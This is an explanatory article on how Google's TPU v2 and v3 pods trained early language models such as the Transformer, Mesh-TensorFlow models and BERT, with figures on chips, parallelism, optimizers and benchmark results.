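# Google's TPU pods and the early large language models, from the Transformer to LaMDA

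## What TPU v2 and v3 pods were and how they trained a model

A Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is a chip that Google designs for neural networks and runs in its own data centres. Between 2017 and 2021, Google researchers produced a series of influential language models: the Transformer, BERT, T5, Meena and LaMDA. They trained most of these on TPUs. The published Transformer experiments of 2017 ran on eight NVIDIA GPUs (graphics processors, the usual hardware for such work), although a common account has TPUs in use from the beginning. Google began using TPUs when it scaled the design up. How far the chips shaped the later models depends on what training requires of hardware and on the rather unusual machine Google had built for it.

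### One step of training

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters or weights, together with a fixed recipe of multiplications and additions that turns text into predictions. Training starts from random weights and repeats one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass the machine runs a batch of examples through the model and measures how far the predictions miss; that measure is the loss. In the backward pass it works through the layers in reverse and finds, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved a little. These slopes together make up the gradient. Then comes the weight update:

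new weights = old weights − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that keeps each move short.

Training a model takes much more computation and memory than running a finished one. The backward pass adds its own multiplications. It also needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, so the machine has to store them, and they can take ten times as much memory as the weights. Google's production models would have taken 60 to 400 days to train on a single TPU v2 chip, according to Norrie, Patil and colleagues in *Google's Training Chips Revealed*. A faster chip would not have ended the long training times, because researchers with a chip fast enough for their current problem would often just pick a larger one, as *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) points out.

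Training needs many chips, but the steps must run in order because each one starts from the weights the previous step produced. The chips can instead split the batch within each step.

### Data parallelism and all-reduce

In data parallelism every processor holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch. With N processors, number *i* computes a gradient gᵢ from its share, and the update needs the average of them all:

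g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

The all-reduce operation adds up the gradients and sends the total to every processor. Each processor then makes the same update to its copy of the weights, so the copies stay identical. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one processor had handled the whole batch.

Cores that train a model together have to synchronise its weights, and this communication can take a lot of time. In *Benchmarking TPU, GPU, and CPU Platforms for Deep Learning*, Wang, Wei and Brooks (2019) measured the effect at Harvard on a TPU v2 board with four chips and eight cores. They compared utilisation, which is the average speed a program achieves divided by the hardware's peak speed. For plain fully connected networks, the best utilisation dropped from 100% on one core to 62% on eight. Larger batches narrowed the gap because they add computation while the number of weights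 to synchronise stays the same.

Doubling the batch size halves the number of training steps only up to a point, after which the returns shrink and eventually disappear. Google's engineers treated 256 to 8,192 examples as the range of batch sizes over which training scales perfectly without losing accuracy. With a batch of 8,192, each of the 2,048 cores in a full TPU v3 pod gets four examples. Each core then does so little computation between one all-reduce and the next that a slow network would leave the chips idle for much of the time.

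Data parallelism also limits the size of the model, because every core keeps a whole copy, which must fit in that core's memory however many cores there are. A common training method stores four 32-bit numbers per parameter (the weight, its gradient and two running averages), or 16 bytes. At that rate, roughly half a billion parameters fill the 8 GiB of a TPU v2 core, before counting any intermediate results. To train a larger model, engineers have to split it over several cores, which is called model parallelism.

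### Why Google built a supercomputer

Google's first TPU could run trained models but not train them. While it was being fabricated in late 2014, Google's engineers saw that training had become the bottleneck. Colleagues thought a training chip would be too complicated. "So we decided to build a training supercomputer, instead", Norman Jouppi, one of the TPU's architects, told Gartenberg for *TPU transformation* (2024).

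Google's engineers built the TPU pod as a single machine with its own network, although it would have been easier to plug the new chips into a cluster of ordinary servers, where large training jobs ran at the time. In those clusters, worker machines computed gradients and sent them to separate parameter servers, which held the weights. The workers did not wait for one another, so some computed gradients from weights that were already out of date. The engineers could build a dedicated network because training traffic is predictable and consists mostly of all-reduce. A network for that one pattern can be simpler and faster than a general one, and if it is fast enough, the workers can run in lockstep without parameter servers.

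The Transformer was still three years away, so the team did not design the hardware for it. Jouppi told Gartenberg that they expected future models to rely on tensor mathematics (operations on large arrays of numbers) but knew little else about them. They gave up the last 10 to 20% of possible optimisation to avoid tying the chip to the models of the day. That flexibility soon proved useful. In *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) put Transformers at 21% of Google's production workload 15 months after the Transformer paper's formal publication in December 2017.

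### Inside the chip

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which a TPU does in a systolic array, a grid of 128 by 128 small units that each multiply and add. One matrix, usually of weights, is held in the grid while the other moves through it from the side. On each clock cycle, every unit multiplies the incoming number by the one it holds, adds the product to a running sum from its neighbour, and passes the incoming number and the new sum to the next units. A number fetched once from memory is therefore used by a whole row of units. This saves energy because in an ordinary processor, as Jouppi explains in *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025), control logic and fetching use most of the energy of a matrix multiplication, and the arithmetic uses comparatively little.

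The grid's 16,384 units perform 32,768 operations per clock cycle, counting multiplications and additions separately. A TPU v2 chip has two such grids, one in each core. Bigger grids do more work per number fetched, but small matrices leave part of them unused. In Google's simulations of image networks, four 128-by-128 grids reached 37 to 48% utilisation, compared with 22 to 30% for a single 256-by-256 grid with the same total number of multipliers.

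It is hard to supply data quickly enough to a grid this fast, so TPU v2 uses high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor that deliver about 700 gigabytes a second. Even so, Wang and colleagues calculated that a program must do about 75 operations for every byte it fetches to keep the processor from waiting on memory. Large batches help here too, because each fetched weight is then used for more examples. The Transformer they tested came close to using the processor fully, but it still spent about a fifth of its running time on operations limited by memory speed.

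The number format is the other economy. Computers store a number with a fractional part roughly as scientists write it, as digits and an exponent. The digits give precision and the exponent gives range. Including one bit for the sign, the formats divide their bits like this:

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 32-bit | 8 | 23 |
| Standard 16-bit | 5 | 10 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 |

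Using 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones saves memory and circuitry, but gradients can be tiny, and the standard 16-bit format rounds anything below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero. Programmers can get around this with loss scaling, which means multiplying the loss by a large constant before the backward pass and dividing it out afterwards. Bfloat16 doesn't need loss scaling because its 8-bit exponent gives it the same range as the 32-bit format, down to about 10⁻³⁸. It is less precise, but neural networks tolerate that well. To keep rounding errors from accumulating, the chip multiplies in bfloat16 and adds in 32 bits. Bfloat16's shorter fraction also makes the multiplier circuit roughly half the size of the standard 16-bit one. According to Jouppi, the format began in Google's software, which was already dropping the lower half of 32-bit numbers to save storage.

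### From chip to pod

Each chip has four links, one to each neighbour in a two-dimensional grid. The links at the edges wrap round to the opposite side, so every row and column forms a ring and the whole grid forms a torus. A full machine of directly linked chips is called a pod, with 16 by 16 chips in version 2 and 32 by 32 in version 3. The chips route the traffic themselves, without separate switches. The 32 links between the two halves of a v2 pod can together carry about 2 terabytes a second in each direction, about 2.5 times what a conventional switch of the time could offer a cluster of 64 servers.

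All-reduce suits the rings well. *Exploring the limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs* (2020) describes the procedure for several v3 pods joined together. On a single pod, every chip first cuts its gradient into 32 pieces. The pieces travel round the column, and each chip adds its own values as they pass, until every chip holds the column total for one piece. The chips then repeat this along the rows with just that piece, a thirty-second of the data, so each chip ends up with the pod-wide total for 1/1,024 of the gradient. It updates only the corresponding weights, and the new values travel back round the rings to every chip. *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods* (2019) describes dividing the weight update in the same way, so that the cores don't all repeat the same work. For BERT and the Transformer, Google's engineers also sent the gradients in bfloat16, which halves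 the traffic.

For version 3 the designers doubled the number of grids per core, raised the clock speed by about 30%, doubled the memory and cooled the chips with liquid. Jouppi and colleagues give these figures:

| | TPU v2 (2017) | TPU v3 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip | 46 TFLOPS | 123 TFLOPS |
| Memory per chip | 16 GiB | 32 GiB |
| Chips in a full pod | 256 | 1,024 |
| Memory in a full pod | about 4 terabytes | about 33 terabytes |

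One TFLOPS is a trillion floating-point operations (such as multiplications) per second. The 2026 paper mistakenly labels its row for pod memory "PetaBytes". The correct unit, which the paper uses in its text, is terabytes, since 256 chips with 16 GiB each have about 4 terabytes in total. Older sources list the v3 chip at 105 TFLOPS, based on an early figure of 420 TFLOPS for a board of four chips. The 2025 Ironwood pod has about 3,600 times the peak speed of the v2 pod, or about 1,800 times if both are measured in 16-bit arithmetic.

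Few jobs needed a whole pod, and Google usually gave a job a slice of one. In v2 and v3, a slice had to be a block of adjacent chips, so a job that needed 128 chips had to wait until 128 adjacent ones were idle. Papers of the period sometimes count chips and sometimes cores. Each chip has two cores, so a comparison that mixes the two units is off by a factor of two.

### How well the pods performed

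In 2020 Google's engineers published a comparison of their TPUs with Volta, NVIDIA's GPU generation of the same years. On five programs from MLPerf, a set of standard benchmarks, a TPU v3 chip and a Volta were about equal, running 1.8 and 1.9 times as fast as a TPU v2 chip. The engineers also tested six of Google's own production programs, two of which could not run on the GPU because part of the software they needed did not exist for GPUs. On the other four, Volta averaged only 0.4 times the speed of TPU v2, mainly because Google had not added loss scaling to those programs. Without it, they ran mostly in 32-bit arithmetic, which is eight times slower on the GPU than 16-bit arithmetic.

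The Harvard measurements support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues found that a Transformer trained 3.5 times faster on a TPU v2 board than on one Volta GPU. The board has four chips, so each did a little less work than the GPU. The TPU chip's advantage was in cost. It was less than half the GPU's size after adjusting for manufacturing technology, and it drew less power. It was also cheaper to rent, though Google set the price.

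The pods look more impressive. The engineers ran the six production programs on 1,024 TPU v3 chips and compared the speed with perfect scaling, in which 1,024 chips work 1,024 times as fast as one. Norrie and colleagues identify most of the programs:

| Program | Share of perfect speedup |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 99% |
| Translation | 99% |
| Speech recognition | 99% |
| AlphaZero (chess, Go and shogi) | 96% |
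| An unpublished program | 40% |
| RankBrain (ranking of search results) | 14% |

The two poor results come from embeddings, which in these programs are huge lookup tables that cause scattered memory traffic instead of matrix multiplication. A newer version of the unpublished program reached 67%.

The 99% figure should be treated with caution because the people who ran the study all worked on TPUs at Google and chose programs that Google had spent years tuning for the chips. None of the six programs was a Transformer (the translation and speech programs were of the older recurrent type), so the figure may not apply to BERT or T5. The study also had no runs of these programs on a large GPU cluster. The only benchmark that had been run on more than 1,000 chips of both kinds was ResNet-50, an image classifier. Under MLPerf's rules, it reached 52% of perfect speedup on 1,024 TPUs and 41% on 1,536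 GPUs, a modest lead for the TPUs given that the GPU cluster was 50% larger.

Still, if the chips were about equal in speed, any advantage Google's researchers had in training speed must have come mostly from the pod, whose thousand chips behaved, for suitable programs, almost like one very fast chip. GPU clusters of that size existed, but their chips had to communicate through several layers of network.

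### Counting the compute

To compare models trained on different machines, one needs a common measure of the work done. The usual choice is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP:

total FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Papers generally give the number of chips and the training time, and the peak speed is in the table above. Utilisation is the least certain part of an estimate of training compute, because researchers often leave it out. Assuming 60% instead of 30% doubles the estimate. One of Google's production programs ran at 70% of peak on a v3 pod, but it was a showcase rather than a typical program.

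Suppose a team trains a model for ten days on a slice of 64 TPU v3 chips at 40% utilisation. Ten days is 864,000 seconds, so the run uses 64 × 123 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 864,000, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

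## The Transformer, first trained on GPUs and then scaled up on TPUs

Before 2017, the best language and translation models were mostly recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers, called its hidden state, that summarises the text so far. It computes the state at word 100 from the state at word 99, so adding processors doesn't help it get through a text faster. Programmers can run many texts in parallel, but long texts use a lot of memory, which limits how many they can run at once.

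In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google presented the Transformer, a translation model built on attention instead of recurrence. Attention relates every word in a text to every other word and processes them all at once.

### How attention works

The model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one word's query and another word's key sets how much the first word draws on the second. With the vectors of all n words stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation is

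Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The product QKᵀ is an n-by-n table with a score for every pair of words. Dividing by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key, stops the scores from growing so large that the gradients almost vanish. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and multiplying by V gives each word a weighted average of the values. A Transformer layer runs several of these calculations, called "heads", in parallel, each with its own matrices. The base model has eight heads per layer. A feed-forward network then applies two more matrix multiplications, using the same matrices for every word.

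A recurrent layer needs n sequential steps to process n words, while an attention layer needs a fixed number. Total arithmetic grows with n² × d for attention and n × d² for recurrence, where d is the length of a word's vector, so attention needs less only when the text has fewer words than d. In the base model d is 512, and few sentences are that long. The gain in parallelism applies mainly to training, when the correct translation is already available and the model can predict every word of it in one pass, with a mask hiding the later words from each prediction. A trained Transformer still produces its translation one word at a time.

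Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, had been working with recurrent networks and disliked how much time they lost on memory traffic. In *AI Transformed*, an interview in The Batch, he said that multiplying a single vector by a weight matrix means spending 99% of the time reading the matrix from memory. A quick calculation for TPU v2 gives a similar result. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes to fetch and is used for one multiplication and one addition, which is one operation per byte. The chip needs about 75 operations per byte to stay busy, so it would be computing for little more than 1% of the time. A recurrent network can avoid this only by processing many texts together. A Transformer applies each weight to all the words of a text at once, so a single text of 75 words is enough to keep the chip busy.

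### Eight GPUs in 2017

Vaswani's team trained its published models on one machine with eight NVIDIA P100 GPUs, although Google had unveiled TPU v2 in May 2017, a month before the paper appeared. The base model took 100,000 steps of about 0.4 seconds each, or 12 hours. The big model took 300,000 steps of one second, or 3.5 days.

On a standard English–German test, the big model scored 28.4 BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's translations match human ones. The best earlier system, which combined several models, had reached 26.4. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that their model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, less than a third of the earlier system's 7.7 × 10¹⁹. On English–French, the big model scored 41.8, also a record for a single model.

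Google's engineers later ran the same big model on their own chips. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, give times and speeds for eight chips of each kind. The last row of the table divides the average speed by the peak:

| | P100 GPU | TPU v2 | TPU v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3.5 days | 0.81 days | 0.44 days |
| Average speed per chip (TFLOPS) | 6.7 | 28.8 | 61 |
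| Peak speed per chip (TFLOPS) | 19 | 46 | 123 |
| Utilisation | 35% | 63% | 50% |

Eight TPU v2 chips finished training 4.3 times faster than eight P100s. In the same data centre, they used 40 kilowatt-hours of electricity, compared with 221 for the P100s. The measured GPU speed implies that the 2017 run took about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 30% less than the original estimate.

These speed measurements give no reason to think the Transformer needed TPUs, since GPUs had reached the same accuracy first. The P100 was also a rather slow GPU to compare with TPU v2. Patterson and colleagues call it a contemporary of TPU v2, but so was NVIDIA's faster Volta, and in the Harvard tests a TPU v2 chip trained a Transformer slightly more slowly than a Volta did. A team with Voltas would have had about the same speed per chip as Google.

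### Running out of memory

The big Transformer model of 2017 had about 0.21 billion parameters. Training it at 16 bytes per parameter takes 3.4 GB of memory, which fits in the 8 GB of one TPU v2 core. A model with 4.9 billion parameters is too large for one core, because its weights alone take about 20 GB at 4 bytes each. If engineers split the weights evenly over 32 cores, each core holds about 0.6 GB.

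The 2017 team used Adam, an optimizer (a rule for updating the weights) that stores two running averages for each weight. One is the average of the weight's recent gradients, known as momentum, and the other is the average of their squares. Adam uses the second to scale the steps, so that a weight with consistently large gradients doesn't move too far. Storing both averages triples the memory that the weights need.

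Shazeer and Stern (2018), in *Adafactor*, found a way to drop nearly all of this. For a weight matrix with n rows and m columns, Adam's table of squared gradients has n × m entries. Adafactor stores only the sum of each row and the sum of each column, and estimates the entry in row i and column j as

(sum of row i × sum of column j) / sum of the whole table

If a row holds 10% of the total and a column holds 20%, the estimate for the cell where they cross is 2% of the total. The estimate is exact only when all rows have the same proportions. For a matrix of 1,024 by 262,144, a size that Google soon used, this method replaces 268 million numbers with about 263,000.

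Shazeer and Stern also removed momentum, which at first made training fragile. Without momentum or the usual warm-up period of very small steps, Adam failed completely, scoring 0.1 BLEU. They traced the failure to out-of-date averages of squared gradients, which made some steps much too large, and fixed most of it by shrinking any update above a set size. With warm-up, their memory-saving version scored 25.6 BLEU on English–German and ordinary Adam scored 25.4, so the approximation does not seem to have reduced translation quality on this task. Each of these small test runs took less than two hours on one TPU v2.

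For a model of 4.9 billion parameters, Adafactor would cut the memory for weights, gradients and averages from about 78 GB to about 39 GB. That is still five times what a core can hold, so the model itself had to be split across cores.

### Mesh-TensorFlow

Model parallelism was an old idea but hard to use. Programmers had to decide which core should hold which piece of the model, and existing software generated a separate program for each processor, producing code that became very large and slow to compile. Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Mesh-TensorFlow*, noticed that data parallelism avoids these problems because every core runs the same program on a different slice of the batch. They built a programming language that can split any other dimension of the model in the same way.

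The programmer first names each dimension of every tensor, such as a weight matrix or a batch of data. The input to a layer might have the dimensions "batch" and "io", and the layer's weights "io" and "hidden". Next, the programmer describes the processor cores as a grid, or mesh, which also has named dimensions. The mesh need not follow the physical wiring, so 512 cores can form one line of 512 or a grid of 16 by 32. Finally, the programmer writes a layout, which pairs tensor dimensions with mesh dimensions. With the layout "batch → rows", the software cuts every tensor that has a batch dimension into slices, one for each row of the mesh, and copies all other tensors in full to every core.

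The software then works out where the cores have to communicate. If a calculation sums over a split dimension, each core has only part of the sum, and an all-reduce adds the parts together. The layout affects speed and memory use but not the mathematical result. Some layouts aren't allowed. For example, two dimensions of the same tensor can't share a mesh dimension, and every split has to divide evenly.

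Take the Transformer's feed-forward network, with weight matrices W and V:

Y = ReLU(XW) V

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. X has b rows, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the batch, and d columns. W expands each row to h hidden units, and V maps it back to d values. Together, W and V have 2dh weights.

Splitting the batch over n cores is ordinary data parallelism. The forward pass needs no communication, but in the backward pass the cores all-reduce the gradients of all 2dh weights.

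Splitting the hidden layer gives each core some of the columns of W and the matching rows of V. Since ReLU works on each hidden unit separately, a core can compute its own units without the other cores. Multiplying them by its rows of V gives a partial sum for Y, and the cores add their partial sums with an all-reduce. The backward pass needs a similar exchange for the gradient of X. The cores never exchange weights or weight gradients, but every core needs all of X and Y, and the traffic comes to 2bd numbers.

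A grid of r rows and c columns allows both at once, with the batch split over the rows and the hidden layer over the columns. The last column of this table applies the formulas to one feed-forward network of the largest model Google trained this way, with b = 65,536, d = 1,024 and h = 262,144 on 512 cores:

| Split | Numbers all-reduced per core | Communication relative to computation | Largest model |
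|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 2dh | n/b | 537 million |
| Hidden layer | 2bd | n/h | 134 million |
| Both (16 × 32 grid) | 2bd/r + 2dh/c | r/b + c/h | 25 million |

The combined split needs about a twentieth of the traffic of data parallelism and scales better. Under data parallelism, engineers have to double the batch when they double the number of cores to keep communication at the same share of the work, and increasing the batch eventually stops helping. With both splits, they can use four times as many cores by doubling the batch and the size of the hidden layer.

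For the full Transformer, Shazeer's team split the feed-forward layer, the attention heads and the vocabulary along one side of the grid and the batch along the other. Heads are easy to split because they work independently. The layout suits a TPU pod because all-reduce along one side of the grid can be very fast if those cores have direct links, as they do in a torus. The mathematics would have been the same on any machine, but in 2018 the software could produce its single shared program only for TPUs. On groups of GPUs it ran in the older style, with separate instructions for each device, and the team listed a shared program for GPU clusters as future work.

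### What the larger models gained

The biggest run trained a language model of 4.9 billion parameters in 13 hours on 512 TPU v2 cores (256 chips, or one full pod). It ran at 6 PFLOPS (6,000 TFLOPS) out of a possible 11.5, a utilisation of 52%. These figures imply that the run used about 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 17 times the compute of the big translation model of 2017, in less than a sixth of the time. Shazeer and colleagues do not name the optimizer, so it is unclear how much Adafactor contributed.

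They trained seven sizes of the model on two sets of text, the Billion-Word Benchmark and Wikipedia, and measured perplexity. A perplexity of 24 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose among 24 equally likely ones. For Wikipedia, they measured perplexity per piece of a word, so those figures are much lower.

| Parameters (billions) | Hidden units | Billion-Word perplexity | Wikipedia perplexity |
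|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 4,096 | 35.0 | 8.74 |
| 0.22 | 8,192 | 31.7 | 8.03 |
| 0.37 | 16,384 | 28.9 | 7.44 |
| 0.67 | 32,768 | 26.8 | 6.99 |
| 1.28 | 65,536 | 25.1 | 6.55 |
| 2.48 | 131,072 | 24.1 | 6.24 |
| 4.90 | 262,144 | 24.0 | 6.01 |

The previous best single neural network had reached a perplexity of 28.0 on the Billion-Word Benchmark. The last doubling in model size gained almost nothing there, probably because the model was overfitting, meaning it had begun to memorise its training text. Making its predictions slightly less confident lowered the perplexity to 23.5, a record. On Wikipedia, with over 5 billion tokens of text, the largest model was still clearly the best.

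Translation shows a similar pattern. English–French, which had 36 million sentence pairs, improved with every increase in model size, from 41.8 BLEU at 0.15 billion parameters to 43.9 at 2.9 billion. The largest model trained for 22 hours on 64 chips. English–German has only about 4.5 million pairs. Its score rose from 25.5 to 27.5, stayed there when the model doubled in size again, and dropped to 26.7 for the largest model. No size matched the 28.4 that the original Transformer scored in 2017. Shazeer's team presumed that English–German gained less from size because its training set was small. That probably also explains the drop, which they did not discuss separately. With the pod's memory available, these tasks were now limited by the amount of training data.

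Shazeer (2025), in *Hot Chips Keynote*, slides for a chip conference, gives a more vivid comparison from 2018. Two models trained on Wikipedia each wrote an article on Abraham Lincoln. The team had kept the real Lincoln article out of the training text. The model with 33 million parameters described him as a voodoo activist and former alcoholic. The model with 5 billion wrote a plausible biography of an American lawyer and president assassinated in April 1865, although it said he was born in New Jersey and was the 19th president (he was the 16th). Shazeer notes that he picked the samples with mild favouritism.

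In the slides, he also explained why he thought language models needed a supercomputer. A larger model needs more computation per token and more tokens to learn from, so the computation needed for training grows with the square of the model's size. He estimated that one rented TPU v2 could train a model with a billion parameters on a billion tokens in a day. Training a model with a hundred billion parameters on a hundred billion tokens would take about 10¹⁷ operations a second for a week, which is close to the peak speed of a full v3 pod.

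### Did the hardware shape the model?

The Transformer soon took over Google's TPUs. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, break down the company's TPU workload by type of network for April 2019 and October 2022, and Jouppi and colleagues add the figures for 2026:

| | April 2019 | October 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 21% | 57% | 74% |
| Recurrent networks | 21% | 2% | under 0.5% |

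The 2019 column covers both training and running finished models, while the other two cover only training, so the columns don't measure growth exactly. The shares are also weak evidence of what caused the growth, because Transformers succeeded on other hardware too. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-3 on NVIDIA GPUs.

The designers of TPU v2 have written that special circuits for recurrent networks would have been of little use once those networks fell out of favour. The chip was designed before the Transformer, so any influence at this stage must have run from the chip to the model.

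"It feels like the algorithms are following the hardware", Shazeer said in a 2025 podcast interview, Patel's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. Chips had become much better at arithmetic than at moving data, and multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes about N³ operations on only N² numbers, so methods built on matrix multiplication did well. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, agreed and described TPUs as low-precision machines for linear algebra that researchers then wanted to exploit. He guessed that if memory had become cheap instead, AI would rely more on looking things up in very large memories.

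Two senior Google employees said this more than seven years after the event, and they were talking about deep learning in general. Neither claimed that TPUs led to attention. Shazeer told Patel that the idea was more or less in the air, and in his interview with The Batch he talked about "today's hardware" without mentioning TPUs.

The documents from 2017 are better evidence, but they support only the more modest claim that the Transformer's designers cared about parallel hardware, and the same design choices help on both GPUs and TPUs. Vaswani's team compared two common forms of attention with similar theoretical complexity and noted that the dot-product form was much faster in practice because it could use highly optimised matrix multiplication code. In *Transformer*, a blog post from August 2017, Google Research wrote that recurrent networks made poor use of "TPUs and GPUs".

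The influence of the pods is easier to see in the models of 2018. Shazeer's team increased the size of the hidden layer and the number of attention heads in proportion to the number of cores, which kept communication and memory per core constant. The word vectors stayed at 1,024 dimensions, while the hidden layer grew from 4,096 units to 262,144.

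## BERT and T5, pre-training on slices of a pod

By 2018 Google's largest English–German models had outgrown the supply of translated sentences. To get around this kind of shortage, engineers can pre-train a model on a large amount of ordinary text, which needs no translations or labels, and then adapt it to a task with whatever labelled examples they have. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) did this with a Transformer at Google and set records on eleven language tasks.

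Devlin's team trained BERT to fill in blanks. They picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, replaced most of them with a blank marker, and had the model predict the original tokens from the words on both sides. Because the marker never appears in real tasks, they left one in ten of the chosen tokens unchanged and swapped another one in ten for a random token. They also trained the model to predict whether two passages followed each other in the source text.

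The next stage, fine-tuning, adapts the model to a task. Engineers add a small output layer and continue training all the weights on the task's labelled examples. Each result in the BERT paper took at most an hour of fine-tuning on one Cloud TPU (a board with four chips), or a few hours on a GPU. Only the pre-training needed a large machine, and the same pre-trained model could be fine-tuned for many tasks.

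### Four days on 64 chips

Devlin's team pre-trained BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, on 16 TPU chips and BERT-large, with 340 million, on 64. Each run took four days and used 3.3 billion words of text from books and English Wikipedia. At 16 bytes per parameter, BERT-large needs about 5.4 GB, so a single core could hold the whole model and data parallelism would have been enough.

Attention takes a lot of computation on long passages, so the team used passages of 128 tokens for the first 90% of the million steps. For the last 10%, it used full passages of 512 tokens so that the model could learn the later positions. If every batch still had 256 passages, this reduced the training total from about 131 billion tokens to 43 billion.

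Devlin and colleagues don't state whether the chips were v2 or v3, and other accounts disagree with each other. The researcher Tim Dettmers assumed v2 in a blog post the same month. *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning* (You, Li and colleagues, 2019) and *Multi-Node BERT-Pretraining* (Lin, Li and Pekhimenko, 2020) name v3, but neither paper is reliable on this point. The first gives 16 chips and three days, and the second gives 64 chips and just over 80 hours. The version matters for estimates of training compute because a v3 chip has 2.7 times the peak speed of a v2 chip.

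Devlin's team also trained BERT in several sizes and fine-tuned each one on tasks including MNLI and MRPC. MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another and has 392,000 training examples. MRPC tests whether two sentences mean the same thing and has only 3,600.

| Layers | Length of word vectors | Perplexity on hidden words | MNLI accuracy (%) | MRPC accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 768 | 5.84 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
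| 6 | 768 | 4.68 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| 12 (BERT-base) | 768 | 3.99 | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 3.54 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| 24 (BERT-large) | 1,024 | 3.23 | 86.6 | 87.8 |

Larger models did better even on the tiny MRPC dataset, whereas the largest English–German model of 2018 had done worse than smaller ones. On RTE, a test similar to MNLI but with 2,500 examples, BERT-large scored 70.1 and BERT-base 66.4. Fine-tuning BERT-large on small datasets sometimes failed, so for scores such as the one for RTE, the team made several attempts and kept the one that did best on validation data. The scores in the table are averages of five attempts.

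Compute was only part of the reason for BERT's success. BERT-base was the same size as OpenAI's first GPT model, which reads only from left to right, but it averaged 79.6 to GPT's 75.1 on GLUE, a collection of language tests. BERT's training method contributed more to this gap than its additional training text did. When Devlin's team retrained BERT-base to read from left to right, without the exercise on pairs of passages, its MRPC accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 77.5%.

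### From days to 76 minutes

With BERT's original batch of 256 passages, most of the 2,048 cores in a full v3 pod would have been idle. Yang You's team, mostly at Google, raised the batch to at least 32,768 passages.

Batches this large usually harm training. Over the same amount of text, a larger batch means fewer weight updates, so each update has to achieve more. Engineers compensate by raising the learning rate, but if they raise it too far, the updates overshoot and training becomes unstable, or the finished model does worse on new examples. Layers also differ in the size of their weights and gradients, so a learning rate that suits one layer may be much too high for another.

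You and colleagues' optimizer, LAMB, sets the size of the step separately for each layer. It starts from the step u that Adam would take, including a small pull of the weights towards zero, and rescales it:

change in a layer's weights = −η × ‖w‖ × u / ‖u‖

Here w is the layer's weights, and the double bars mean the length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Dividing by ‖u‖ leaves only the direction of the step, and multiplying by ‖w‖ makes the step's size proportional to the length of the layer's weight vector. With η = 0.01, each step changes every layer by 1% of that length. In practice, the team kept ‖w‖ between a lower and an upper limit. The method ignores the size of the gradient, which does little harm with a large batch because an average over thousands of examples gives a reliable direction.

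The team measured accuracy on SQuAD, a test in which a model finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. F1 measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Optimizer | Batch size | Steps | TPU v3 chips | Time | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 512 | 1,000,000 | 16 | 81.4 hours | 90.4 |
| LAMB | 512 | 1,000,000 | 16 | 82.8 hours | 91.8 |
| LAMB | 4,096 | 125,000 | 128 | 11.6 hours | 91.1 |
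| LAMB | 32,768 | 15,625 | 1,024 | 101 minutes | 91.5 |
| LAMB | 65,536, then 32,768 | 8,599 | 1,024 | 76 minutes | 90.6 |

Other optimizers did worse with large batches. AdamW, a variant of Adam, reached only 88.1 with a batch of 16,384 and gave no usable model in the 76-minute setting, even after extensive tuning. LARS, an earlier method that also adjusts each layer separately, failed at 32,768, the largest batch of 512-token passages that fitted in the pod's memory. For the fastest run, the team doubled the batch size during the short-passage stage. When it switched to long passages, it raised the learning rate from zero again to keep training stable.

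With 64 times as many chips, the 101-minute run was 49 times as fast as LAMB on 16 chips, or 77% of the ideal speedup. Yang You and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the all-reduce, since BERT-large has about 300 million gradients to exchange and ResNet-50 only 25 million. They report 100% efficiency for the 76-minute run, but this is partly because the chips exchanged gradients less often. For most of that run, each chip processed twice as many passages per step as in the original. Cutting the last 25 minutes also lowered the F1 score by almost a point, although it stayed just above the original's.

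### Did BERT need TPUs?

According to Google Research's *Open Sourcing BERT*, Cloud TPUs were the "missing piece" that made BERT work so well, because they let the team experiment and debug quickly. Google was also renting out Cloud TPUs at the time.

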